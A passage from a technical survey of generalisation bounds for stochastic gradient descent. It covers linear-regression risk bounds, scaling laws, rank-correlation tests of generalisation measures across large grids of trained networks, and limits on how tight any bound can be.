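| 0.001 | 3 | 3.7 | 0.0004 | 0.037 | 0.42 |

Reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the variance by a factor of 3.2 but raises the bias by a factor of 31 for the fading target and 3.2 for the flat one. The sum of variance and bias is lowest at the middle step size for the fading target and at the largest step size for the flat target, where the bias exceeds the variance at every step size.

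With all constants included, the upper bound for the fading target is 0.017 at $\eta=0.1$ and 0.0055 at $\eta=0.01$. Both are small compared with the unavoidable loss of 0.5 from label noise, so the bound is informative. The lower bounds are 0.00008 and 0.00004, about 200 and 140 times smaller than the upper bounds. Zou and colleagues describe their bounds as matching up to constants, but the constants are so large that the theorem does not prove that 0.01 is the better step size here.

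For one pass over the data, the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues for convex losses decreases as the step size shrinks, while the least-squares dimension bound of Camuto and colleagues decreases as the step size grows, up to a threshold near the stability limit. Both bound only the generalisation gap. The excess risk also includes the error from failing to learn, so it can be lowest at an intermediate step size.

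To evaluate the formula before training, we need to know $w^*$, the noise level and the spectrum. We can estimate the spectrum from the inputs alone, but $w^*$ is what training is meant to find. The a priori estimate of E and colleagues has the same problem, because it depends on the norm of the unknown target function.

### Which spectra let SGD generalise

The excess risk vanishes as $n$ grows only if $D$ grows more slowly than $n$. The excess risk falls as $n^{-1/2}$ if the eigenvalues decay as $i^{-2}$ and $w^*$ has finite length, and as $\log n/n$ if the eigenvalues decay exponentially.

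Zou and colleagues tested three spectra with 2,000 weights and the fading target. With eigenvalues $1/i$, SGD fitted the training noise and predicted badly. With $1/(i\log^2i)$, it also fitted the noise but predicted well, which is the "benign overfitting" of the title. With $1/i^2$, it predicted well without fitting the noise. For this last spectrum, the smallest-norm weights that fit the training data exactly, which full-batch gradient descent eventually reaches, cannot achieve vanishing excess risk. SGD generalises here because a single pass is too short to fit the data completely.

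### Decaying steps

Engineers usually shrink the step size during training and keep the final weights instead of an average. *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) analyses this for step sizes that stay constant, then halve at regular intervals. The bounds keep the same form, with roughly $n/\log n$ in place of $n$. For $n=10{,}000$ and logarithms to base 2, that is about 750 effective steps. The initial step size must also be smaller by a logarithmic factor.

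They also compared halving the step size with schedules that eventually shrink it as a power of the step number, like the $1/k$ steps in most non-convex stability bounds. For the same sum of step sizes, the variance under a power schedule is at least as high as under halving on every problem, up to constants.

### Several passes over the data

With repeated passes, SGD draws its examples from a fixed training set. Averaged over those draws, its weights at each step equal those of full-batch gradient descent, because the update is linear. The expected excess risk is therefore that of gradient descent plus a term for SGD's spread around gradient descent. *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this term the fluctuation error and bounds it in terms of $\eta$, $T$, $n$ and the spectrum, for models that can fit the training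 data exactly.

The fluctuation error is always positive, so SGD has a higher risk than gradient descent with the same $\eta$ and $T$, but it needs less computation. For eigenvalues $1/i^2$, SGD reaches the same order of risk with about $\sqrt n$ times as many steps but about $\sqrt n$ times fewer example gradients. With 10,000 examples, both factors are about 100, ignoring logarithms. Uniform stability does not capture this difference, because both methods have the same stability bound for smooth convex losses.

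### SGD, gradient descent and weight decay

In all these formulas, $1/(\eta n)$ plays the role of $\lambda$ in ridge regression (least squares with weight decay), so a smaller step size acts like a stronger penalty. In *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed that, for a broad class of Gaussian problems, SGD with a tuned step size matches the best ridge regression if it has a logarithmic factor more examples. On some problems, ridge regression needs nearly the square of the number of examples SGD needs.

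How SGD compares with ridge regression depends on the class of problems. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that, over all problems in which the labels are linear in the inputs apart from noise, each method can be far better than the other on some problems. Single-pass SGD can use only limited step sizes, so its implicit penalty cannot be much weaker than $\log n/n$. For the flat target in the table, the bias dominates and a weaker penalty would help. Gradient descent can run for as long as necessary, and with a suitable stopping time its risk is always within a constant factor of that of ridge regression.

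However, gradient descent does not always beat one-pass SGD. In the paper's counterexample, a single direction with eigenvalue $n^{-0.9}$ carries the whole signal, and at least $n^2$ tiny directions have a total variance of about 1. For gradient descent, the tiny directions act like an extra penalty of about $1/n$ that no stopping time can remove. The excess risk of gradient descent is therefore at least of order $n^{-0.2}$, while that of one-pass SGD is of order $\log n/n$.

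Ignoring constants, this advantage of SGD over gradient descent appears only at around $10^{30}$ examples. With $n=10{,}000$, the signal direction has an eigenvalue of 0.00025, and the paper's step-size schedule leaves at least three quarters of the initial excess risk. When the $i$-th eigenvalue falls as a power of $i$, gradient descent is never worse than SGD by more than a constant factor.

### Scaling laws

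Scaling laws are formulas fitted to experiments in which the test loss of large models falls as a power of model size and a power of data size. They conflict with textbook theory, which predicts that variance grows with the number of weights and eventually makes larger models worse. In *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the SGD formulas to explain why larger models do not get worse.

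Their model sees an infinite-dimensional input only through $p$ random combinations of its coordinates, so $p$ is the model size. The eigenvalues are $\alpha_i=i^{-r}$ with $r>1$, and the flat target is replaced by random weights of the same typical size in every direction. Writing $n'=n/\log n$, the law for one pass of SGD is

$$\text{risk}=\sigma^2+\Theta\big(p^{-(r-1)}\big)+\Theta\big((\eta n')^{-(r-1)/r}\big),$$

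where $\Theta$ means "equal up to constant factors". The second term arises because $p$ combinations cannot represent the whole input, and the third is the bias. The variance is about $\min\{p,(\eta n')^{1/r}\}/n'$, which is always of lower order. The same effect is visible in the flat-target column of the table, where the bias at $\eta=0.1$ is ten times the variance. In simulations with $\eta=0.1$ and $r=2$, the fitted exponents were 1.07 for model size and 0.49 for data, against predictions of 1 and 0.5.

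Lin and colleagues cite two estimates for language models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. If $r-1=0.34$, the linear law predicts a data exponent of 0.25, close to their 0.28. A later replication by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. No choice of $r>1$ makes the data exponent larger, as it is in the replication, because the linear law always makes it smaller than the model-size exponent. The law describes a linear model with squared loss, so its agreement with the first estimate could be a coincidence.

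The best step size depends on how quickly the contributions to the initial risk decay across directions. Suppose the $i$-th direction contributes $\alpha_iu_i^2=i^{-s}$. For $s\le r$, a constant step size is optimal. For $r<s<r+1$, the variance matters at large steps, and if the model is large enough, the optimal step size shrinks as $n'^{\,r/s-1}$, where $n'$ is the effective sample size. With $r=2$ and $s=2.5$, this is $n'^{-0.2}$, so the step size should fall by about a third when $n'$ grows tenfold.

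*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) extended the law to several passes. If $s<r$, repeated examples help as much as new ones for up to about $n^{r/s-1}$ passes, ignoring logarithms and constants. With $r=2$, $s=1.5$ and $n=10{,}000$, that is about 21 passes. For large models the excess risk then falls as $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/4}$ for one pass, and simulations gave exponents close to both values. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found that reused data behaves roughly like new data for up to four passes in language models. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) solves a different linear case, in which the number of useful passes grows only as a power of $\log n$.

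Other work varies the schedule, the data or the optimiser:

- **Schedules.** *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) predicts the whole loss curve of SGD instead of the final loss. Its predictions closely matched the average of 1,000 runs under three schedules, including one in which the step size rises and falls in cycles.
- **Synthetic data.** *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) keeps the same cut at $1/(\eta n)$ and the same $D$. The noise level becomes a weighted average over the two sources of data, and new terms appear for drift and fluctuation.
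- **Data mixtures and precision.** *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the law of Lin and colleagues, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) studies low-precision arithmetic with the same split of the risk.
- **SignSGD.** This method uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) and *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) compare it with SGD on power-law spectra.

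### What the conditions on the data require

The constant $\varphi$ comes from a condition on fourth moments. A simpler condition that implies it is bounded kurtosis in every direction $v$:

$$\mathbb E\big[(v^\top x)^4\big]\le\kappa_4\,\big(\mathbb E[(v^\top x)^2]\big)^2.$$

For Gaussian inputs $\kappa_4=3$. The condition fails when the input's component along some direction is almost always zero and occasionally large. Suppose each input is a vector with a 1 for one word of a vocabulary and a 0 for every other word. For a word with probability $q$, the second and fourth moments both equal $q$, so $\kappa_4$ must be at least $1/q$. If the rarest word appears once in 10,000 inputs, $\varphi$ must be at least 10,000 and the theorem allows only step sizes below 0.0001. Zou and colleagues conjecture that a weaker condition would cover such data, and they treat it separately in their later comparison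 with ridge regression.

The noise condition is milder. In every direction, the gradient noise at $w^*$ must be at most $\sigma^2$ times the variation of the inputs in that direction. Independent label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ satisfies this with equality. The upper bound allows labels that are not linear in the inputs, provided the errors of the best linear model are not too large on unusual inputs, but the lower bound requires a linear relationship.

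### What does not carry over to neural networks

The proof relies on two properties of linear regression. First, the Hessian of the population risk is the data covariance, so one can know the curvature before training. Second, each update is linear in the weights, so the average squared error at one step determines its value at the next. Neither property holds in a neural network, so the data spectrum is not enough to predict which directions training will learn. The formulas can still apply to the very wide networks of Arora and colleagues, which behave like linear models.

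The step sizes are also smaller than those of interest in network training. In the example, the upper bound requires $\eta<0.20$, while full-batch gradient descent is stable up to $2/\alpha_1=2$. These results all use a batch size of 1, and Lin and colleagues leave larger batches, momentum, Adam and the cross-entropy loss of language models to future work.

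## Do the explicit bounds agree with each other and with experiments?

The explicit bounds lead to conflicting choices of step size. The table compares the main bounds for a fixed number of steps. Every bound also depends on the number of examples $n$.

| Bound | What it limits | What it contains | If $\eta$ rises, the bound | What stays hidden | Computable before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
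| Stability, convex loss (Hardt and colleagues) | Expected gap | $\eta$, $T$ | rises | Nothing, but $L$ is a worst case | Yes |
| Stability, weight decay (Hardt and colleagues) | Expected gap | $\lambda$ | stays the same after many steps | Nothing, but $L$ depends on $\lambda$ | Yes |
| Localised cover (Park and colleagues) | Gap | $\eta$, curvature | falls until $\eta=1/G$ | Nothing if the loss is strongly convex | Yes |
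| Dimension, least squares (Camuto and colleagues) | Gap after infinitely many steps | $\eta$, $b$, $\lambda$ | falls until close to the stability limit | Coupling constant $M$ | Only the dimension |
| Sharpness dimension (Tuci and colleagues) | Worst gap on a set of weights | $\eta$, $b$, data and curvature, through the Hessians | can rise or fall | Mutual information or a stability parameter | No |
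| Noisy SGD, summed over steps (Negrea and colleagues) | Expected gap | $\eta$, $b$, $T$, $\beta$ | rises | Nothing, but $L$ is a worst case | Yes |
| Temperature (Harel and colleagues) | Gap averaged over the noise | $\beta$, initial loss | stays the same | The effect of finite steps | Yes |
| Curvature limit $2/\eta$ (Liang and colleagues) | Gap of flat networks | $\eta$, shape of the data | falls | Size of the outputs, some constants | Partly |
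| Linear regression (Zou and colleagues) | Excess risk | $\eta$, $T$, data spectrum, which is also the curvature | can rise or fall | Best weights $w^*$, label noise | Only if $w^*$ is known |

### How bounds with opposite trends can all hold

Two upper bounds can both be true when one rises with $\eta$ and the other falls, because the generalisation gap only has to stay below the lower one. In the example problem, least squares with weight decay, the stability bound with projected weights is 0.040 at every step size up to 0.91. The dimension bound falls from 7.9 times the range of the loss at $\eta=0.1$ to 2.6 times at $\eta=0.9$. It is vacuous at all these step sizes because it exceeds the range of the loss, so its fall is not evidence that the gap falls.

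The bounds also describe different moments of training. At a step size of zero, the weights never move, so the expected gap is zero, and the convex stability bound is also zero. The dimension formula tends to infinity as $\eta$ approaches zero, but it describes the weights after infinitely many steps, and a run with tiny steps takes very long to approach that limit.

Some of the bounds limit different quantities. The linear-regression bound covers the excess risk, not only the gap. A bound on the worst gap over a set of weight vectors has to cover the vector with the largest gap. If 999 of 1,000 weight vectors have a gap of 0.02 and one has a gap of 0.2, the average gap is about 0.02, but a valid bound on the worst gap must be at least 0.2.

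The bounds also rest on different assumptions. Hardt and colleagues assume a convex loss for the first row, Liang and colleagues assume a two-layer ReLU network, and Harel and colleagues assume noise and infinitely small steps. An ordinary deep network trained with SGD violates most of these conditions, so only experiments can show which trend, if any, applies to it.

### Testing a bound on a grid of runs

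Researchers usually train models on a grid, for example five step sizes by five batch sizes, and check whether the bound and the gap rank the runs in the same order. For $N$ runs with bounds $\mu_i$ and gaps $g_i$, Kendall's coefficient is

$$\tau=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\operatorname{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i-g_j).$$

It ignores the size of the bound, so a vacuous bound can score a perfect 1. It can also hide a consistent error, as the following six invented runs show.

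| Step size $\eta$ | Batch size $b$ | Gap (points) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.03 | 32 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 128 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 6 | 1 |

The six runs form 15 pairs. The bound and the gap give the same order in the 12 pairs with different step sizes, and the opposite order in the three pairs that differ only in batch size. The coefficient is $(12-3)/15=0.6$, which looks respectable even though the bound is wrong in all three batch-size pairs. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) attributes this weakness to the coefficient treating all settings alike.

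Yiding Jiang and colleagues at Google proposed a "granulated" coefficient in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. For each setting, they average Kendall's coefficient over groups of runs that differ only in that setting. The mean over all settings is $\Psi$. In the example, the bound scores 1 for step size and −1 for batch size, so $\Psi=0$. In their own experiments, a measure that ranked networks by depth and broke ties at random would have had an overall coefficient of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of 0.11.

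A high $\Psi$ does not show that the measured quantity influences the gap, since the formula $1/\eta$ would also score 1 for step size in the example. Tan and colleagues raised this objection to the fractal dimensions, and Jiang and colleagues tried to address it with a second test. For each choice of up to two settings, they calculate how much one can learn about the order of two runs by gap from their order by the measure when those settings are known, and they keep the smallest result. They could not hold all the settings fixed, because then no variation would remain to explain.

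### What 2,187 networks showed

Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings of a convolutional network, with three values each, which gives $3^7=2{,}187$ models on CIFAR-10. With repetitions and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000. They stopped each run when the training loss reached about 0.01, since runs with different training losses would let the loss itself predict the gap. They compared more than 40 measures, including these:

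| Measure | Learning rate | Batch size | Overall $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.665 | −0.262 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Number of weights | 0 | 0 | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.049 | 0.252 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.705 | 0.526 | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for weight size | 0.762 | 0.570 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.536 | 0.380 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

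The spectral-norm bound, which resembles the one by Bartlett and colleagues, tended to rank runs in the wrong order for all seven settings. Measures based on sharpness did best. The adjusted sharpness measure had about the same $\Psi$ as the true gap with added noise of standard deviation 2 percentage points, but its overall coefficient was lower.

Jiang and colleagues also ranked runs by learning rate alone, on the common belief that larger rates generalise better. This ranking scored 0.733, so the run with the larger rate had the smaller gap in about 87 per cent of pairs. The best sharpness measure scored 0.762 on learning rate, which is only slightly higher, and it requires a trained network.

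Any formula that falls as $\eta$ rises, with everything else fixed, would also score 0.733 here. The least-squares dimension bound and the $2/\eta$ bound both fall this way, but neither theorem covers these networks, so the score cannot confirm them. The temperature bound, which has no $\eta$, would score 0. The convex stability bound is hard to score because it depends on the sum of the step sizes, and runs with smaller steps needed more steps to reach the same training loss.

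### Averages and worst cases

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a satisfactory theory should predict reasonably well in every case it is meant to cover, not just on average. It uses the sign-error, the share of pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order. The average sign-error is $(1-\Psi)/2$, so a $\Psi$ of 0.516 means that about a quarter of the comparisons were wrong. The average does not show whether these errors are scattered or concentrated. A measure that is always right about nine changes and always wrong about the tenth has an average error of 0.1 and a worst-case error of 1.

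Dziugaite and colleagues varied learning rate, width, depth, the number of training examples and the dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). Each comparison changed one of these, for example from two layers to three, with ten random seeds for each setting. They made about 1.6 million comparisons for 24 measures. Every measure had at least one change for which it predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation error with every seed.

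Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some norm-based ones sometimes grew with $n$, the problem Nagarajan and Kolter had found. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when networks grew from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five, with nearly all the failures on CIFAR-10. Width barely affected the generalisation gap, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the statistical noise, which Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out.

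This test is severe because a single failure among thousands of comparisons gives a measure the worst possible score. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also reported the 90th percentile of the errors, and on SVHN alone some measures were fairly reliable for 90 per cent of the changes.

The two studies disagree about the learning rate. Dziugaite and colleagues found that norm-based measures predicted its effect better than other measures. In the earlier study, the spectral norm had the wrong sign and the path norm scored close to zero, while sharpness did well. The experiments covered different ranges of settings and treated noise differently. Most of the earlier models also used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and none of the later ones did. A measure's success with one family of networks is therefore weak evidence that it will work for another.

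### When the bound moves and the model does not

Dziugaite and colleagues used a linear classifier to illustrate how a bound can track the generalisation gap without describing its cause. The classifier separates two classes with a plane, and training picks the smallest weights that put every example on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. A standard bound on its error is proportional to the length of these weights. Multiplying the weights by 10 after training makes the bound ten times larger but doesn't change the plane or any prediction. The length predicts the error only because the training rule makes it depend on the margin.

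*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, a June 2026 paper by Alexandre Lemire Paquin, Brahim Chaib-Draa and Philippe Giguère, directly compares bounds with test error. They trained a one-hidden-layer network on MNIST and fitted a power law to each of the test error, their own bound and a 2022 margin bound by Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj. The table gives the fitted exponents as percentage changes.

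| Quantity | Tenfold batch size, $\eta=0.01$ | Tenfold batch size, $\eta=0.05$ | Double width, $\eta=0.01$ | Double width, $\eta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | −6% | −5% | −3% | −7% |
| 2022 margin bound | −27% | −42% | +69% | +37% |
| New bound | +20% | −30% | +21% | +30% |

The test error hardly changed with batch size, whereas the bounds changed several times as much. At $\eta=0.01$ the two bounds moved in opposite directions. At $\eta=0.05$ the new bound fell mostly between batch sizes of 200 and 500 and was almost flat from 500 to 2,000. Both bounds grew with width, while the test error fell slightly.

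At MNIST's real sample size of 60,000, both optimised bounds equal 1, the trivial value. To compare trends at all, the researchers evaluated the bounds as if there were 6 billion examples for the batch-size test and 100 billion for the width test.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if small changes to training that barely affect the model's performance change the measure drastically. They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on Fashion-MNIST with increasing training set size $n$. With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as $n$ grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near $10^{-1}$, with no steady trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely differed between the three setups.

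The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training example, falling slowly with SGD and rising with Adam at the higher learning rate. Zhang and Louis compare measures by calculating how much each one varies between runs with nearly the same test error, after subtracting the variation from random seeds. Path norms, spectral distances and standard PAC-Bayes measures scored badly. The number of weights scored almost perfectly, but only because training doesn't change it.

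### What the step size means in a normalised network

Part of the fragility comes from normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside many modern networks. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a positive number $c$ does not change the output. If this holds for all the weights, the loss at $cw$ equals the loss at $w$, and the gradient at $cw$ is $1/c$ times as long. Therefore

$$cw-c^2\eta\,\nabla\hat F(cw)=c\,\big(w-\eta\,\nabla\hat F(w)\big).$$

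A run with weights 10 times larger and steps 100 times larger makes the same predictions at every step. Zhang and Louis prove a related result, that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay is equivalent to training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a weight decay that changes over time. The second version can inflate the weights, and any measure based on their size, without changing the predictions.

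The value of $\eta$ alone therefore has no fixed meaning in such a network. In the rescaled run, the gradient limit $L$ along the path is 10 times smaller and the curvature $G$ is 100 times smaller, so $L^2\eta$ and $\eta G$ are unchanged. The stability bound, the noisy-SGD bound and the dimension bounds use the step size mainly in these combinations. They could stay the same under the rescaling if $L$ and $G$ were measured along the run, but then they could no longer be computed before training. A formula that combines $\eta$ with the length of the weights in some other way could change even though the model had not.

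One objection is that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which solution training finds. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the predictions change, but they object to large changes when predictions and test error stay nearly the same. They recommend comparing optimisers at matched points, such as the first epoch with perfect training accuracy.

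They instead recommend the PAC-Bayes bound that Louis had proposed with Valle-Pérez, which estimates the probability that random weights fit the training data. It correctly ranked two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty, while a widely used PAC-Bayes measure based on the trained weights gave almost the same values for all three. But the recommended bound ignores the optimiser, which is partly why it is stable.

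A tight bound can also mislead. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained some of the tightest known PAC-Bayes bounds by compressing the network. Zhang and Louis found that most of the bound's value came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and grew with $n$, while the complexity term stayed nearly flat on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound may describe the compression better than it explains why the original network generalises.

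### Why no bound can be tight for every dataset

Better proofs would not remove all of these failures, because any bound has to leave some possibilities open. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and the training data show that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both $x$ and $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ modulo 19 fit the data, but the first predicts that 0 goes to 0 and the second that 0 goes to 9. Each belongs to a class of 361 functions, so a union bound gives the same guarantee for both classes. The bound limits the gap between training and test error, but expecting low training error from one class and not the other requires an assumption about the data.

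Nagarajan and Kolter's examples concern only proofs by uniform convergence. In 2023, Gastpar and colleagues proved limits on bounds designed for a particular algorithm, and these limits apply to any method of proof. They hold even for formulas that use $\eta$, $b$ and $T$, so making a bound explicit does not avoid them.

One of their cases has 11 labels. Each input is a string of numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is the remainder when a weighted sum of them is divided by 11. Any two different rules of this kind agree on exactly 1/11 of the inputs, so a learned rule has an error of either 0 or 10/11. Suppose the algorithm prefers rules that use only the first $n$ numbers in the string. If the true rule is one of these, $n$ examples are usually enough to identify it, and the error is 0. If the true rule uses other numbers as well, some preferred rule usually still fits all $n$ labels, and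 the algorithm returns it with an error of 10/11. The training error is 0 either way, and the training set doesn't show whether the true rule is one of the preferred ones.

On a suitable mixture of such problems, no estimate comes within about 0.45 of the true error more than 60 per cent of the time, while guessing either 0 or 10/11 by coin toss succeeds half the time. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the result matters for neural networks because some architectures can provably learn two-label problems with SGD. Real image data may be very different, and they acknowledge that one could reasonably care about tightness in a few practical cases instead.

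*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies how accurately an algorithm's error on new data can be estimated, on average over a fixed collection of data distributions. For classes of VC dimension $d$ and at most $\sqrt d/10$ examples, there are collections for which every estimate is wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. This holds for every algorithm that always fits the data with a rule from a particular subset of the class. The condition on the number of examples is restrictive, since 50,000 examples would require $d$ to be at least 250 billion. The paper leaves open what happens with more examples.

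The paper also gives two conditions under which tight bounds exist. An algorithm has a tight bound on a collection of distributions if it is stable enough there, meaning that removing several training examples changes its loss little. If some other algorithm learns all the distributions in the collection accurately, then every algorithm has a tight bound there, stable or not, because the accurate model's predictions can stand in for the correct answers.

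For a loss between 0 and $B$, the best known high-probability bounds on the generalisation gap that use only the stability parameter $\epsilon$ are of order $\epsilon+B/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proves that no general bound of this kind can be of lower order. With $B=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the second term is 0.01 whatever the step size. In the example problem without weight decay, with $L=1$, $\epsilon$ was also 0.01 after one epoch at $\eta=0.5$. Halving the step size would halve $\epsilon$ but lower the total only from 0.020 to 0.015, ignoring constants.
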